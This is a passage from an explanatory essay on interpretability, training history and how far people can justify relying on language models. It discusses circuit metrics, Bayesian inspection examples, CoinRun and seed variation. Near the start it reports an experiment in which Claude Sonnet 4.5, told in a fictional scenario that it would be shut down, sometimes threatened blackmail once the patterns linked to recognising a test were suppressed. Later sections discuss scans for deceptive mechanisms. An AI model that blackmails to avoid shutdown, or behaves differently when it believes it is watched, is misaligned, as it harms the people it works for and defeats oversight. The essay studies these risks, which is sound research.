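The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

One experiment examined how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In an invented scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. When the researchers turned off the patterns linked to recognising a test, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. Turning them off may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the result doesn't show how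 often it would behave like this in real use. Still, the experiment shows that the model's clean record in this scenario was weaker evidence than it looked, and researchers couldn't have learnt that from the record alone.

The paper behind the announcement, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the method as imperfect and incomplete. In its basic form, the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the word lists it produces for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

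### What share of behaviour can researchers explain?

These studies give several percentages that are easy to mistake for an answer to this question.

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Prompts for which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight | The other prompts, and how well the sample represents ordinary use |
| 60–80% | Variation in one behaviour that a typical circuit accounts for | All the model's other behaviours |
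| Under 10% | Internal activity in the word patterns found in 2026 | How the rest of the activity works |
| About 3% | Features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, if it has a billion | How the features work together |

The 60 to 80 per cent range comes from Barez and colleagues, who cite no study for it. A circuit here is a group of connected parts that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. The last figure comes from Amodei, who reported 30 million features and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Nobody has measured what share of a large model's overall behaviour people can explain.

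An account of a model's mechanism could explain almost all of the variation in its behaviour and still leave out what matters most for reliability. For example, it might correctly describe how the model handles 9,999 prompts in 10,000, but not the different mechanism that produces a wrong answer on the remaining one.

Researchers check an explanation mainly by interfering with the network. They can disable the circuit, to see whether the behaviour needs it, or disable everything else, to see whether the circuit is enough. Barez and colleagues express the results as two ratios:

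necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

If a model normally gets 90 per cent of answers right, but only 30 per cent without the circuit, it has lost two-thirds of its accuracy, so the circuit's necessity is 0.67. If the circuit alone gets 63 per cent right, it preserves 70 per cent of the model's accuracy, so its sufficiency is 0.7. Other parts of a network sometimes take over when researchers disable one, so a circuit with a low necessity score may still contribute when the network is intact.

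More demanding checks swap activity between prompts. Suppose researchers claim that one part of a model represents only which state a city is in. They can replace that part's activity on a prompt about Dallas with its activity on a prompt about Houston. If the claim is true, the model should still name Austin as the state capital. A method called causal scrubbing uses this idea. If they use activity from a prompt about Oakland instead, the answer should change to Sacramento. Researchers call this an interchange intervention.

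These exchanges test the steps of an explanation as well as its result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) insist on this distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods, so a description of one would match the other's outputs but be wrong about how it works. Likewise, the stand-in used in circuit tracing may reproduce the model's answers by steps that the model does not take.

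Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation on five criteria: whether the importance it assigns to each part matches that part's real effect, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it still holds after changes such as a new random seed or a reworded prompt, whether the parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. To test the last criterion, they suggest asking people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and measuring how much it improves their accuracy.

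That experiment comes closest to testing whether causal understanding justifies relying on a system, because it measures whether an explanation helps people predict untested cases. But Barez and colleagues report that the field still has no standard evaluation, and that many papers show results only on chosen examples.

### Could a scan show that a model is safe?

Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan for models, which would detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people. In 2025 he expected this within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

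Being able to detect most serious faults would help a good deal. Suppose an assessor thinks a network is 50 per cent likely to have no serious faults, and a scan would reveal nine out of ten such faults without raising false alarms. If the scan finds nothing, the assessor's confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent. After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses would then be about 7 per cent, compared with 40 per cent without the scan. But the assessor would need to know the scan's detection rate, and developers can measure it only on faults they know about, such as ones that colleagues have planted.

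Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2023 that safety evaluations should examine how well developers understand their models. Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it would not choose to, especially if it can recognise a test. Under his proposal, developers would have to demonstrate their understanding but could choose how to obtain it. A lack of understanding would count against a model even if it had passed all its tests.

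However, safety depends largely on what a model does not contain. Nanda, who led the clock-addition study and now works at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers can find evidence for a mechanism that deceives people, but it is very hard to prove that there isn't one, because they may have missed it. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report that they found no such circuit among the connections they examined, not that none exists.

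Nanda doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, through interpretability or anything else. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers interpretability's most ambitious vision probably dead. But Nanda still thinks interpretability research is worth funding, which makes sense if its errors differ from those of other tests. If two scans each missed one fault in ten, independently of each other, both would miss only one in a hundred.

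Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In 2025 they argued that a large network is a complex system like the weather, and that nobody should expect to reduce it to a few mechanisms a person can hold in mind. They favoured studying larger patterns of activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their own field depends on the opposite assumption, that people can understand the procedures used by networks that generalise well. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

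The evidence so far does not settle this. Clock addition supports the optimists, but it has a short mathematical solution, and there may be no short account of how to write a good letter. The 2026 work on Claude partly fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice, because researchers learned something useful about a model's behaviour by reading broad patterns without tracing how the weights produce them.

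Some information from inside a network can help testers estimate reliability even if nobody understands the mechanism. Suppose a model fails only when three particular words appear in a row, and each word has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in its place. The failure rate is one in a billion, so ordinary testing would take billions of trials. A tester who suspects those words can make each appear half the time, so that the model fails on one trial in eight. Each word is then 500 times too common, so the tester weights each failure by (1/500)³. Multiplying that weight by one eighth gives the true rate of one in a billion. Estimating it this way takes perhaps a few hundred trials.

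It is hard to know which inputs to make more common. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used the slopes of the network's output to choose them in small language models. They also tried fitting a simple statistical curve to the network's internal activity and extending it to estimate how often a rare output would occur. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and choosing the inputs worked better. But Wu and Hilton estimated the chance of one chosen output on inputs drawn from a simple, fully specified distribution. An assessor of a commercial chatbot doesn't have such a distribution, and usually can't list every output that would count as a failure.

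### Do people really trust only what they understand?

The case for understanding depends on two assumptions that can be challenged: that we understand designed systems, and that people would be wrong to depend on things we don't understand.

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software included a routine that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal speed was higher, and the number that represented it was too large for the space the routine allowed. Engineers knew what each part did, but had not noticed that the routine relied on Ariane 4's lower speed. Boiten concedes that software engineering has had less success with properties that depend on how the whole system behaves, such as security and the use of computing resources.

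Even sorting programs can have faults that years of wide use don't expose. In 2015, researchers trying to prove that a widely used sorting routine in the Java programming language was correct found that certain very long lists could make it crash.

These cases show that a designed system is not always understood, but also that understanding helps people find and fix faults. Within weeks, investigators traced the Ariane failure to a single conversion between number formats. The researchers who found the sorting fault could say which lists would trigger it, correct the routine and prove that the corrected version was free of it. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, its developer can retrain the model but usually cannot identify the fault or show that it has gone.

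In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew a stronger objection from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood. They rely on trials to tell whether such drugs work. Reasoning from a partly understood mechanism can also do harm. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial, patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo.

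London is right that good evidence of results can justify relying on something nobody understands, and that such evidence should outweigh a plausible story about mechanism. A partial explanation of a language model deserves the same caution. But old evidence about aspirin still applies because the compound is the same as it was a century ago and human bodies have hardly changed. Developers replace their language models every few months, so evidence about an old model may not apply to a new one. Trials also provide little evidence about groups of people who did not take part. Thalidomide seemed a safe sedative until pregnant women took it and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations. Nobody understood the drug's mechanism well enough to predict this.

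The last challenge concerns the methods of interpretability. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard techniques from their field to a simulated microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran three early video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their results. In one experiment, they disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study how brain damage affects behavior. Some transistors, when disabled, stopped one game but not the others.

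Each of these transistors carries out a small logical step that happened to be essential to one game's instructions, so the chip has no "Donkey Kong transistors". The other techniques also produced patterns that looked meaningful, but they did not reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores values and does arithmetic.

Researchers who disable parts of a neural network could make the same mistake, but they can read every value in the network, repeat an experiment exactly, and test predictions more specific than that the model will fail. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, as it should if the explanation is correct. The chip's designers could also explain clearly how it works, so the techniques failed because they were inadequate, not because there was no explanation to find.

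Jonas and Kording suggested that neuroscientists test their methods on systems whose workings they already know. Barez and colleagues recommend similar tests for interpretability methods, using cases such as small networks with known mechanisms and artificial tasks for which researchers know the correct circuit. If a method fails these tests, its results should not count as evidence about a commercial model, though a method that passes may still fail on a network with many thousands of times as many weights.

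## Why does history matter if the present state fixes behaviour?

Interpretability researchers try to predict a network's behaviour from its present state. Knowing how the network developed could be another reason to rely on it, but if the present state fixes behaviour, this knowledge seems to add nothing.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, begin with a tennis ball in the air. Anyone who knows its position, its velocity and the forces on it can calculate where it will land, and it makes no difference who threw it. Networks are similar in this respect. Suppose a company trains a network for three months and then copies the weights to another computer. The copying takes minutes, and no training example has ever passed through the second machine, but it gives the same answers as the first. In symbols:

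*P*(output | input, state, history) = *P*(output | input, state)

Statisticians say that the state "screens off" the history, meaning that once you know the state, knowing the history doesn't help you predict the output. For this to hold, the state has to include everything that affects the output, such as the weights, the code that runs them and any notes stored from earlier conversations. Many chatbots choose each token partly at random, so the state gives only the probability of each answer, but knowing the history still wouldn't improve the prediction. The same is true of a system that keeps learning in use, because its learning rule is part of its present state.

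If the present state fixes behaviour, history can matter in only two ways. It can be evidence about a present state that people know only in part, or it can provide the standard by which they judge the system's behaviour.

Even developers who can read every weight in a network don't fully know its state, because they can't work out everything the weights imply. If they could, they would have no use for training records.

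### What a good record is worth

An invented example shows how history and inspection combine as evidence about a model. Suppose developers can train a model by a careful route, which leaves a hidden fault in 1 per cent of models, or a hurried route, which leaves one in 20 per cent. Models from both routes do equally well in ordinary tests. An inspection flags 90 per cent of faulty models and 5 per cent of sound ones.

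Of 10,000 models from the careful route, 100 are faulty. The inspection passes 10 of these and 9,405 sound ones, so a model that passes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being faulty. Of 10,000 models from the hurried route, 2,000 are faulty. The inspection passes 200 of these and 7,600 sound ones, so the chance is about 2.6 per cent.

| Training route | Risk before inspection | After passing | After an alarm | After passing a perfect inspection |
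|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1% | 0.1% | 15% | 0 |
| Hurried | 20% | 2.6% | 82% | 0 |

The calculation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a fault after passing = odds before × (0.10 / 0.95)

Passing an inspection divides the odds by 9.5 for a model from either route. History sets the starting odds, which are 1 to 99 for the careful route and 1 to 4 for the hurried one. A model from the hurried route would have to pass three inspections, with independent errors, before its risk fell below that of a careful-route model that had passed one. History also affects how to interpret an alarm, which is probably false for a model from the careful route but probably right for one from the hurried route.

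If the inspection caught every fault and never raised a false alarm, the difference between the routes would disappear. The screening-off argument applies here because a perfect inspection reveals the part of the state that matters. The history becomes more useful as the inspection becomes less accurate.

But to find out that the fault rates are 1 and 20 per cent, somebody would need to train many models by each route and identify the faulty ones by some method better than the ordinary inspection. So this kind of historical evidence depends on the track record of a training route, not of one model. It also applies to a new model only if that model was trained by the same route. Experiments would be needed to show whether real routes differ this much.

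### Structures left over from training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks researchers misread finished networks when they ignore how those networks formed. She calls this mistake "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of the same name in The Gradient. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful only early in training. Or it may have been a side effect all along.

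Her usual example comes from networks that classify images, where some neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she reports that networks perform better if researchers prevent such neurons from forming during training, even though a network might seem to need them to recognise cats. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, cite a 2023 study that identified these neurons as a remnant of early training.

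Disabling a structure in the finished network doesn't always settle whether the network uses it. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* discusses models that learn by filling in blanks in sentences. Attention heads in these models move information between words, and some heads follow grammar. In a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head links "builds" to "bird" and another links it to "nests". In 2019 a team found that removing such heads did more damage than removing others, which suggests that the model depends on them.

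Another explanation, from Saphra, is that the model may have stopped using the heads while other parts adjusted to cancel their output. Removing the heads would then do damage by upsetting that balance, even though they contributed nothing useful. One might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a structure that does nothing in the finished model but was necessary earlier, much as webbed skin for gliding could come before wings.

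To find better evidence, she and her colleagues first compared 25 models that differed only in their random seeds. They found no correlation between how strongly the heads followed grammar and how well the models did on grammar tests. They then followed models through training. The grammatical heads formed abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and scores on a grammar test jumped immediately afterwards. To check whether the timing was a coincidence, they altered the training. Suppressing the heads kept the models poor at grammar throughout, while encouraging them made both the heads and the improvement in grammar appear earlier.

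In her essay in The Gradient, Saphra concedes that watching a network develop isn't enough to establish causal claims. She says these require interventions, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She also accepts that some simple claims need no history, since people knew that eyes were for seeing long before they knew about evolution.

Her experiment shows that the heads had to form for the ability to develop normally, but not that the finished model still uses them. The heads may be like the wooden frame that builders need to put up a stone arch, which they can take away once the arch is finished. Whether a structure is vestigial now is a fact about the present network, so good enough experiments on it could establish this without any history. Saphra's case for studying development is strong because the experiments people can do are imperfect,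 like the inspection in the example above.

Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, doubts that any one procedure will produce conclusive answers about language models, and wants researchers to build a web of evidence in which each piece supports the others. A model's causal history would be part of that web. Barez and colleagues note that comparing versions of a model saved during training can help researchers choose between rival explanations.

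Trott and a colleague studied how models work out which meaning of a word applies, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In a model with 14 million weights, some attention heads began to link "lamb" to the word before it at about the time the model began to tell the two meanings apart. The researchers then disabled these heads in versions saved at different stages, which impaired this ability only after it had appeared. When they reworded the sentences, the heads in small models worked poorly, and may only be looking one word back.

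The history pointed to a few heads worth testing here, and disabling them showed that they contributed to the behaviour. But the rewording would help a user most, because it suggests where the model will fail. A head that attends only to the previous word will probably miss the cue in "the lamb that she had marinated".

### Predicting a network from its recipe

Before training is finished, there is no final state to inspect, so a developer deciding whether to spend months training a model has to predict what it will be like from the data, the objective and earlier runs. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a prediction Darwin made in 1862. He saw an orchid that kept its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Using a theory of how orchids come to have their shapes, he inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Biologists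 found the moth some four decades later.

Developers can predict a model's final loss fairly well from its size and the amount of computing power used to train it. But the loss is an average, so developers can learn little from it about particular failures. Biderman and colleagues describe a simple example, in which a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their real share of it. Matching the proportions in the training pictures to the real ones isn't enough, and no known training method gives the desired result.

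They argue that a theory of training would still be worth having because it would apply to every model a given process produces. An explanation of one set of weights may be obsolete when the developer releases the next model.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, try to say how the data shapes what forms inside a network. They start from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data but work in different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. They then borrow a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. Suppose one solution is simple but slightly inaccurate, and another is accurate but complex. After *n* training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple one is roughly

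Δ*λ* · ln *n* − Δℓ · *n*

Here Δℓ is how much higher the simple solution's loss is, and Δλ is how much more complex the accurate solution is. If Δℓ is 0.01 and Δλ is 10, the simple solution is more probable until there are about 9,100 examples, after which the accurate one is more probable.

The amount of training data, a fact about the model's history, can therefore be evidence about which solution the weights contain. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple solution might look right in training but be dangerous in use. However, the formula describes an idealised learner that applies Bayesian inference to all possible settings of the weights. Gradient descent doesn't necessarily settle on the most probable settings, though the same researchers report that the theory has been a useful guide to how real networks develop. For a commercial model, nobody could list the competing solutions,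 let alone measure Δ*λ*.

In 2021 Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write a "training story", an account of why they expect a training process to produce a safe system. *Notes on "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?"*, a summary of his proposal, describes the story's two main parts. The training goal describes the mechanism the developers want and explains why any model with that mechanism would be safe. The training rationale explains why their data, objective and methods should produce that mechanism rather than another that fits the data equally well.

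Developers training a network to recognise cats might have the goal that it uses the same visual cues as people do, and the rationale that this is the simplest way to fit the pictures. Researchers have since found that image networks often use different cues, so this story was partly false. An advantage of the method is that such a story can be shown to be false. Hubinger also wants developers to ask what would happen if each assumption were wrong. A cat recogniser that uses strange cues may mislabel some cats, but a similar surprise in a more capable system could do serious harm.

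*A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* applies the method to a plan for training AI agents in settings that reward cooperation and checking them with interpretability tools. The plan has no clear training goal, because nobody had described a mechanism that would make the agents keep cooperating in new situations. Without one, there was nothing specific to train for or to look for with the tools.

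Hubinger recognises a serious weakness in arguments about what training tends to produce. Developers have to get these arguments right before training starts, and the arguments provide no way to check whether the expected mechanism is forming. He therefore sees promise in inspecting the network while it trains. This makes a training story most useful as a hypothesis about the network's present state that later inspections can test.

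### Relying on how people made and checked it

People often trust an instrument without understanding it or having any theory of how it came to work. They trust it because competent people built it, tested it and argued about its results. In *Beyond transparency* (2026), the philosopher Juan Durán develops this idea into a view he calls computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

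The evidence of an algorithm's reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which are external to the algorithm. Some concern its technical performance, such as its error rate and how its makers collected the data. Others concern whether it draws on established scientific knowledge. The rest are social, and include replication and debate among experts. Much of this evidence is developmental history, but Durán also counts the algorithm's track record. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics and because other scientists can check what its users report.

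He illustrates the view with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang described in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given a random photograph from each group, it has about a 95 per cent chance of ranking the "criminal" higher. (Durán takes the score to mean that about 95 per cent of the classifications were right, which is a different measure.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the photographs.

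An explanation of the mechanism would show which facial features led to the label but, as Durán argues, it would not justify believing that anyone is a criminal. The network is not based on anything known about the causes of crime, and who counts as a criminal depends on laws and courts. The history of the data raises further doubts. The "criminals" were people the police wanted or the courts had convicted, which is not the same as people who had committed crimes. In 2017 three critics, including the psychologist Alexander Todorov, pointed out that the "non-criminals" in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly while the "criminals" frowned.

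The example works well against trusting a high score alone. It is less convincing against causal understanding, because an explanation that showed the reliance on smiles would have exposed the problem at once. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of explanation could reply similarly.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a more general objection in a 2020 talk. Reliabilists count how often an algorithm is right, but some errors are so bad that one is enough to destroy trust. Suppose a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspect then identifies an innocent person. Its error rate will hardly change, but Humphreys thought people should stop regarding it as reliable.

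Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a serious challenge. He replies that people should first rerun the algorithm under similar conditions to find out whether the error was a random accident. If the error recurs, one of the indicators was probably at fault. The indicator may hold only in certain conditions. For example, a face recogniser tested on bare faces may fail on people in masks, and its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone improves the program. If the indicator was simply wrong, they should replace it with a better one. If an important indicator was missing, wider scrutiny may reveal it. For example, one American patient got a high drug-risk score because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, which a doctor could have discovered by checking her medical history.

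These are sensible rules for responding to an error, but they don't fully answer Humphreys. A network that makes no random choices normally gives the same output for the same input. Running it again can expose a temporary hardware fault, but it can't show whether a mistake is isolated or one of thousands. The rules also apply only after the harm is done, whereas someone deciding whether to use the program needs to estimate beforehand how often it will make serious errors. It would be better to set a separate, much lower limit for those errors, as aviation regulators do for failures that can bring down an aircraft. This would meet Humphreys' point that serious errors matter more, but it would still be hard to show that they are rare enough.

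### What the system is supposed to do

A network's weights determine what it does, but they don't specify what it ought to do. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, as saying that people can't tell from a network's parameters whether it learnt what its designer intended. The network's history might supply a standard for what it ought to do. Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar question for decades, because people say a heart is "for" pumping although nobody designed it.

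In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. In 1984 Ruth Millikan developed a related theory, in which a part's proper function is what its ancestors did that helped get them reproduced. Past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, so a heart too diseased to pump still has that function, and doctors can call it defective.

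In 1975, Robert Cummins offered an account of function that needs no history. A part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system that people want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if they want to explain circulation, but to make a sound if they want to explain what a doctor hears through a stethoscope. Interpretability researchers usually have this sense in mind when they say what a circuit does. But the account has trouble with breakdowns. A heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so it seems to have lost its function, when we want to say that it still has the function and is failing to perform it.

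Donald Davidson's Swampman, from a lecture published in 1987, has become a test for these theories. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy. Davidson used the story to ask whether such a creature would have thoughts, but philosophers soon asked whether its organs would have functions. They would according to Cummins, because Swampman's heart moves his blood, but not according to Millikan, because they are not products of selection. She had considered a similar accidental double in 1984 and accepted that, strictly speaking, it would not even have a heart.

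Many people find this hard to believe. A surgeon would treat a blocked artery in Swampman as she would in Davidson, with the same chance of success. But the historical theories, unlike Cummins's, can explain how a part can be supposed to do something it can't do.

A game-playing network shows why this matters for trained systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with an agent that learnt to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The program rewarded the agent for touching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

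On Cummins's account, nothing in the agent was broken, because its parts contributed to an ability to run to the right, and it ran to the right. On Wright's account, the function of that tendency depends on why training produced it. Training produced it because running right led to the coin, and touching the coin brought the reward. The tendency was therefore for getting coins, and it failed at this when the coin moved.

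In training, running right took the CoinRun agent to both the coin and the end of the level every time, so its behaviour alone doesn't show which of the two the tendency was for. Biologists have the same problem with frogs, which snap at flies but also at small dark pellets. Elliott Sober's answer was to look at what the selection responded to. He described a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but the toy selects for size, not colour. In the same way, CoinRun's program checked whether the agent had touched the coin, not whether it had reached the end. The history therefore gives a fairly clear standard for the agent's behaviour, which is whether it gets the coin.

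Someone who knew from the agent's training history that the coin never moved could have suspected that the agent might ignore it, and this was a good reason to try a level with the coin elsewhere. But they would have needed that test, or an understanding of its mechanism, to find out which tendency the agent had learnt.

Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights. This swamp agent would have no training history, so on Wright's account it would have no function and could not malfunction. But it would miss just as many coins, so anyone who wanted coins would have the same reason not to use it. People can judge a system by what they need from it, whatever its history. The riding school judges its old mare by how safely she carries beginners, even if breeders selected her ancestors for speed.

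A system's history matters more as a standard for its behaviour when nobody has said exactly what the system should do. This is often the case with language models, because no one can write down the right answer to every prompt. However, training may not provide a single standard, because its phases can select for different things. The first phase selects for predicting what people write, including popular mistakes, while later phases usually select for answers that people judge to be accurate. A model that repeats a popular mistake may therefore meet the first phase's standard but fail the later one. The training record can show that both standards shaped the model, but its developers and users still have to decide which one they want it to meet.

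## How much does the course of training change the finished system?

A training record usually lists the data, the objective and the settings of the training program. Developers can follow the same record twice and still get different networks, because training also involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order in which the program reads the data.

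Developers can find out how much chance matters by changing the random seed, training again and comparing the results. They rarely do this with their largest models, because a single run costs so much. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models small enough to train many times.

### What path dependence would mean

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. At one extreme, what a network learns early varies from run to run and is never replaced, so an accident near the start shapes the finished model. At the other, every run produces much the same model, because better mechanisms form late and replace whatever clumsy ones formed early.

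Hebbar and Hubinger ask separately how well we can predict a finished model from a half-trained version of it, and how well we can predict it from another finished model produced by a slightly different training run. They leave open whether one kind of prediction fails when the other works, as people might expect. The answers to the two questions determine which historical evidence is worth collecting.

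| | Half-trained version predicts the finished model | Half-trained version predicts little |
|---|---|---|
| Other runs predict it | Both kinds of record help | Results from other runs help |
| Other runs predict little | Only this run's own saved versions help | Neither helps, so people have to examine the finished model |

In the example of the careful and hurried training routes, a long track record for one careful-route model is good evidence about the next if path dependence is low. If path dependence is high, the 1 per cent fault rate is still the right starting point for a new careful-route model, but the good behaviour of other careful-route models adds little, so people would need evidence about the new model's own training run.

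High path dependence would help developers who can check some property only while a model is still fairly simple. If they confirm halfway through training that a model answers honestly, and such properties persist, they can still rely on that result when training ends. But high path dependence would also make it risky for one company to copy another's safe training procedure, since small differences in the copy might change the outcome.

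### Equal scores on the ordinary test

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network at the time, 50 times, changing only the random seed. On average, the networks got 75.9 per cent of ordinary test pictures right, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically be about half a point apart on the ordinary pictures and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones.

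There was no clear link between a network's score on ordinary pictures and its score on pixelated ones. So a developer who chose the best of the 50 networks by the ordinary test would have been choosing more or less at random as far as pixelated pictures were concerned.

D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, because the training data doesn't determine which of many equally good networks the procedure will return. A more familiar problem arises when the data is misleading. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer came to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Every copy trained on those photographs would probably learn the same bad habit, and someone who looked through the photographs could have predicted it. With underspecification, examining the data can reveal at most that different networks are possible, not which one training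 will produce.

The team found similar differences in medical systems. They trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training. The networks performed similarly on photographs from the types of camera used in training, but their performance varied more on a new type. Two of the networks estimated the probability of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but their errors followed different patterns on the new one. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions also seemed to vary more in accuracy on one skin type than overall, though the researchers called that result exploratory.

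These systems are now old, but the researchers also had some evidence from a larger one, an image network trained on far more pictures. They repeated its last stage of training 30 times. Across these runs, the standard deviation of its scores on pixelated pictures was 0.8 points, a third of the smaller network's. On pictures with altered contrast, however, it was 1.9 points, about 20 times the figure for ordinary pictures. Better training had raised the average scores, but results still varied by chance from run to run.

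### Ten seeds for each size

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful set of repeated training runs for language models. It contains models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of each batch of text.

Average accuracy was much the same across seeds, and abilities appeared at similar points in training. Agreement on individual answers was weaker. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two models will sometimes agree by luck:

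*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models finished with a *κ* of about 0.5. On a test with four possible answers, where chance agreement is about a quarter, this means two models would choose the same answer to about five questions in eight. A developer who had tested one model could have said roughly how often another would fail, but much less accurately which questions it would fail on. In the terms used earlier, the recipe gave good evidence about reliability but poorer evidence about predictability.

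Two of the 50 training runs, both of the largest model size, were outliers in which the loss suddenly jumped. Van der Wal and colleagues also found early signs of such instability in the weights, which suggests that a log of the run would be worth keeping.

Other repeated runs have gone less smoothly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of an ordinary recipe that differed only in their starting weights and data order. Three failed to converge. The standard measure is perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the average loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. The five successful models had perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, while the failures had 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. An ordinary test exposes failures this large, so they affect the developer's budget more than they affect users.

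Differences between training runs are harder to notice when they don't affect the average loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly on several benchmarks across eight random seeds, although perplexity was fairly stable. Substantial variation remained when the developers fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights. The stable averages of the smaller models are therefore not a general rule.

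### How models drift apart and come back together

A comparison of finished models doesn't show when they became different. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds at each size through training. At each stage they compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token *s*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

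KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · ln [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)]

The result is zero if the models give every token the same probability, and rises as they disagree.

The models went through four phases. For about the first 16 steps, they were alike because each gave every token nearly the same probability. By step 256 they had become even more alike, because they had learnt how common each token is, and models can learn this from the data whatever their seed. Between steps 256 and about 2,000 they began to use the surrounding words, each in its own way, and rapidly grew apart. Their average predictions kept improving during this phase, so models can get better at a task while becoming less alike. After step 2,000 or so, they slowly converged again.

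In the last phase, larger models came back together faster, while the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Trott saw the same pattern in his own work on when models learn to prefer "I gave him the ball" to "I gave the ball to him", where seeds of larger models agreed sooner and more closely.

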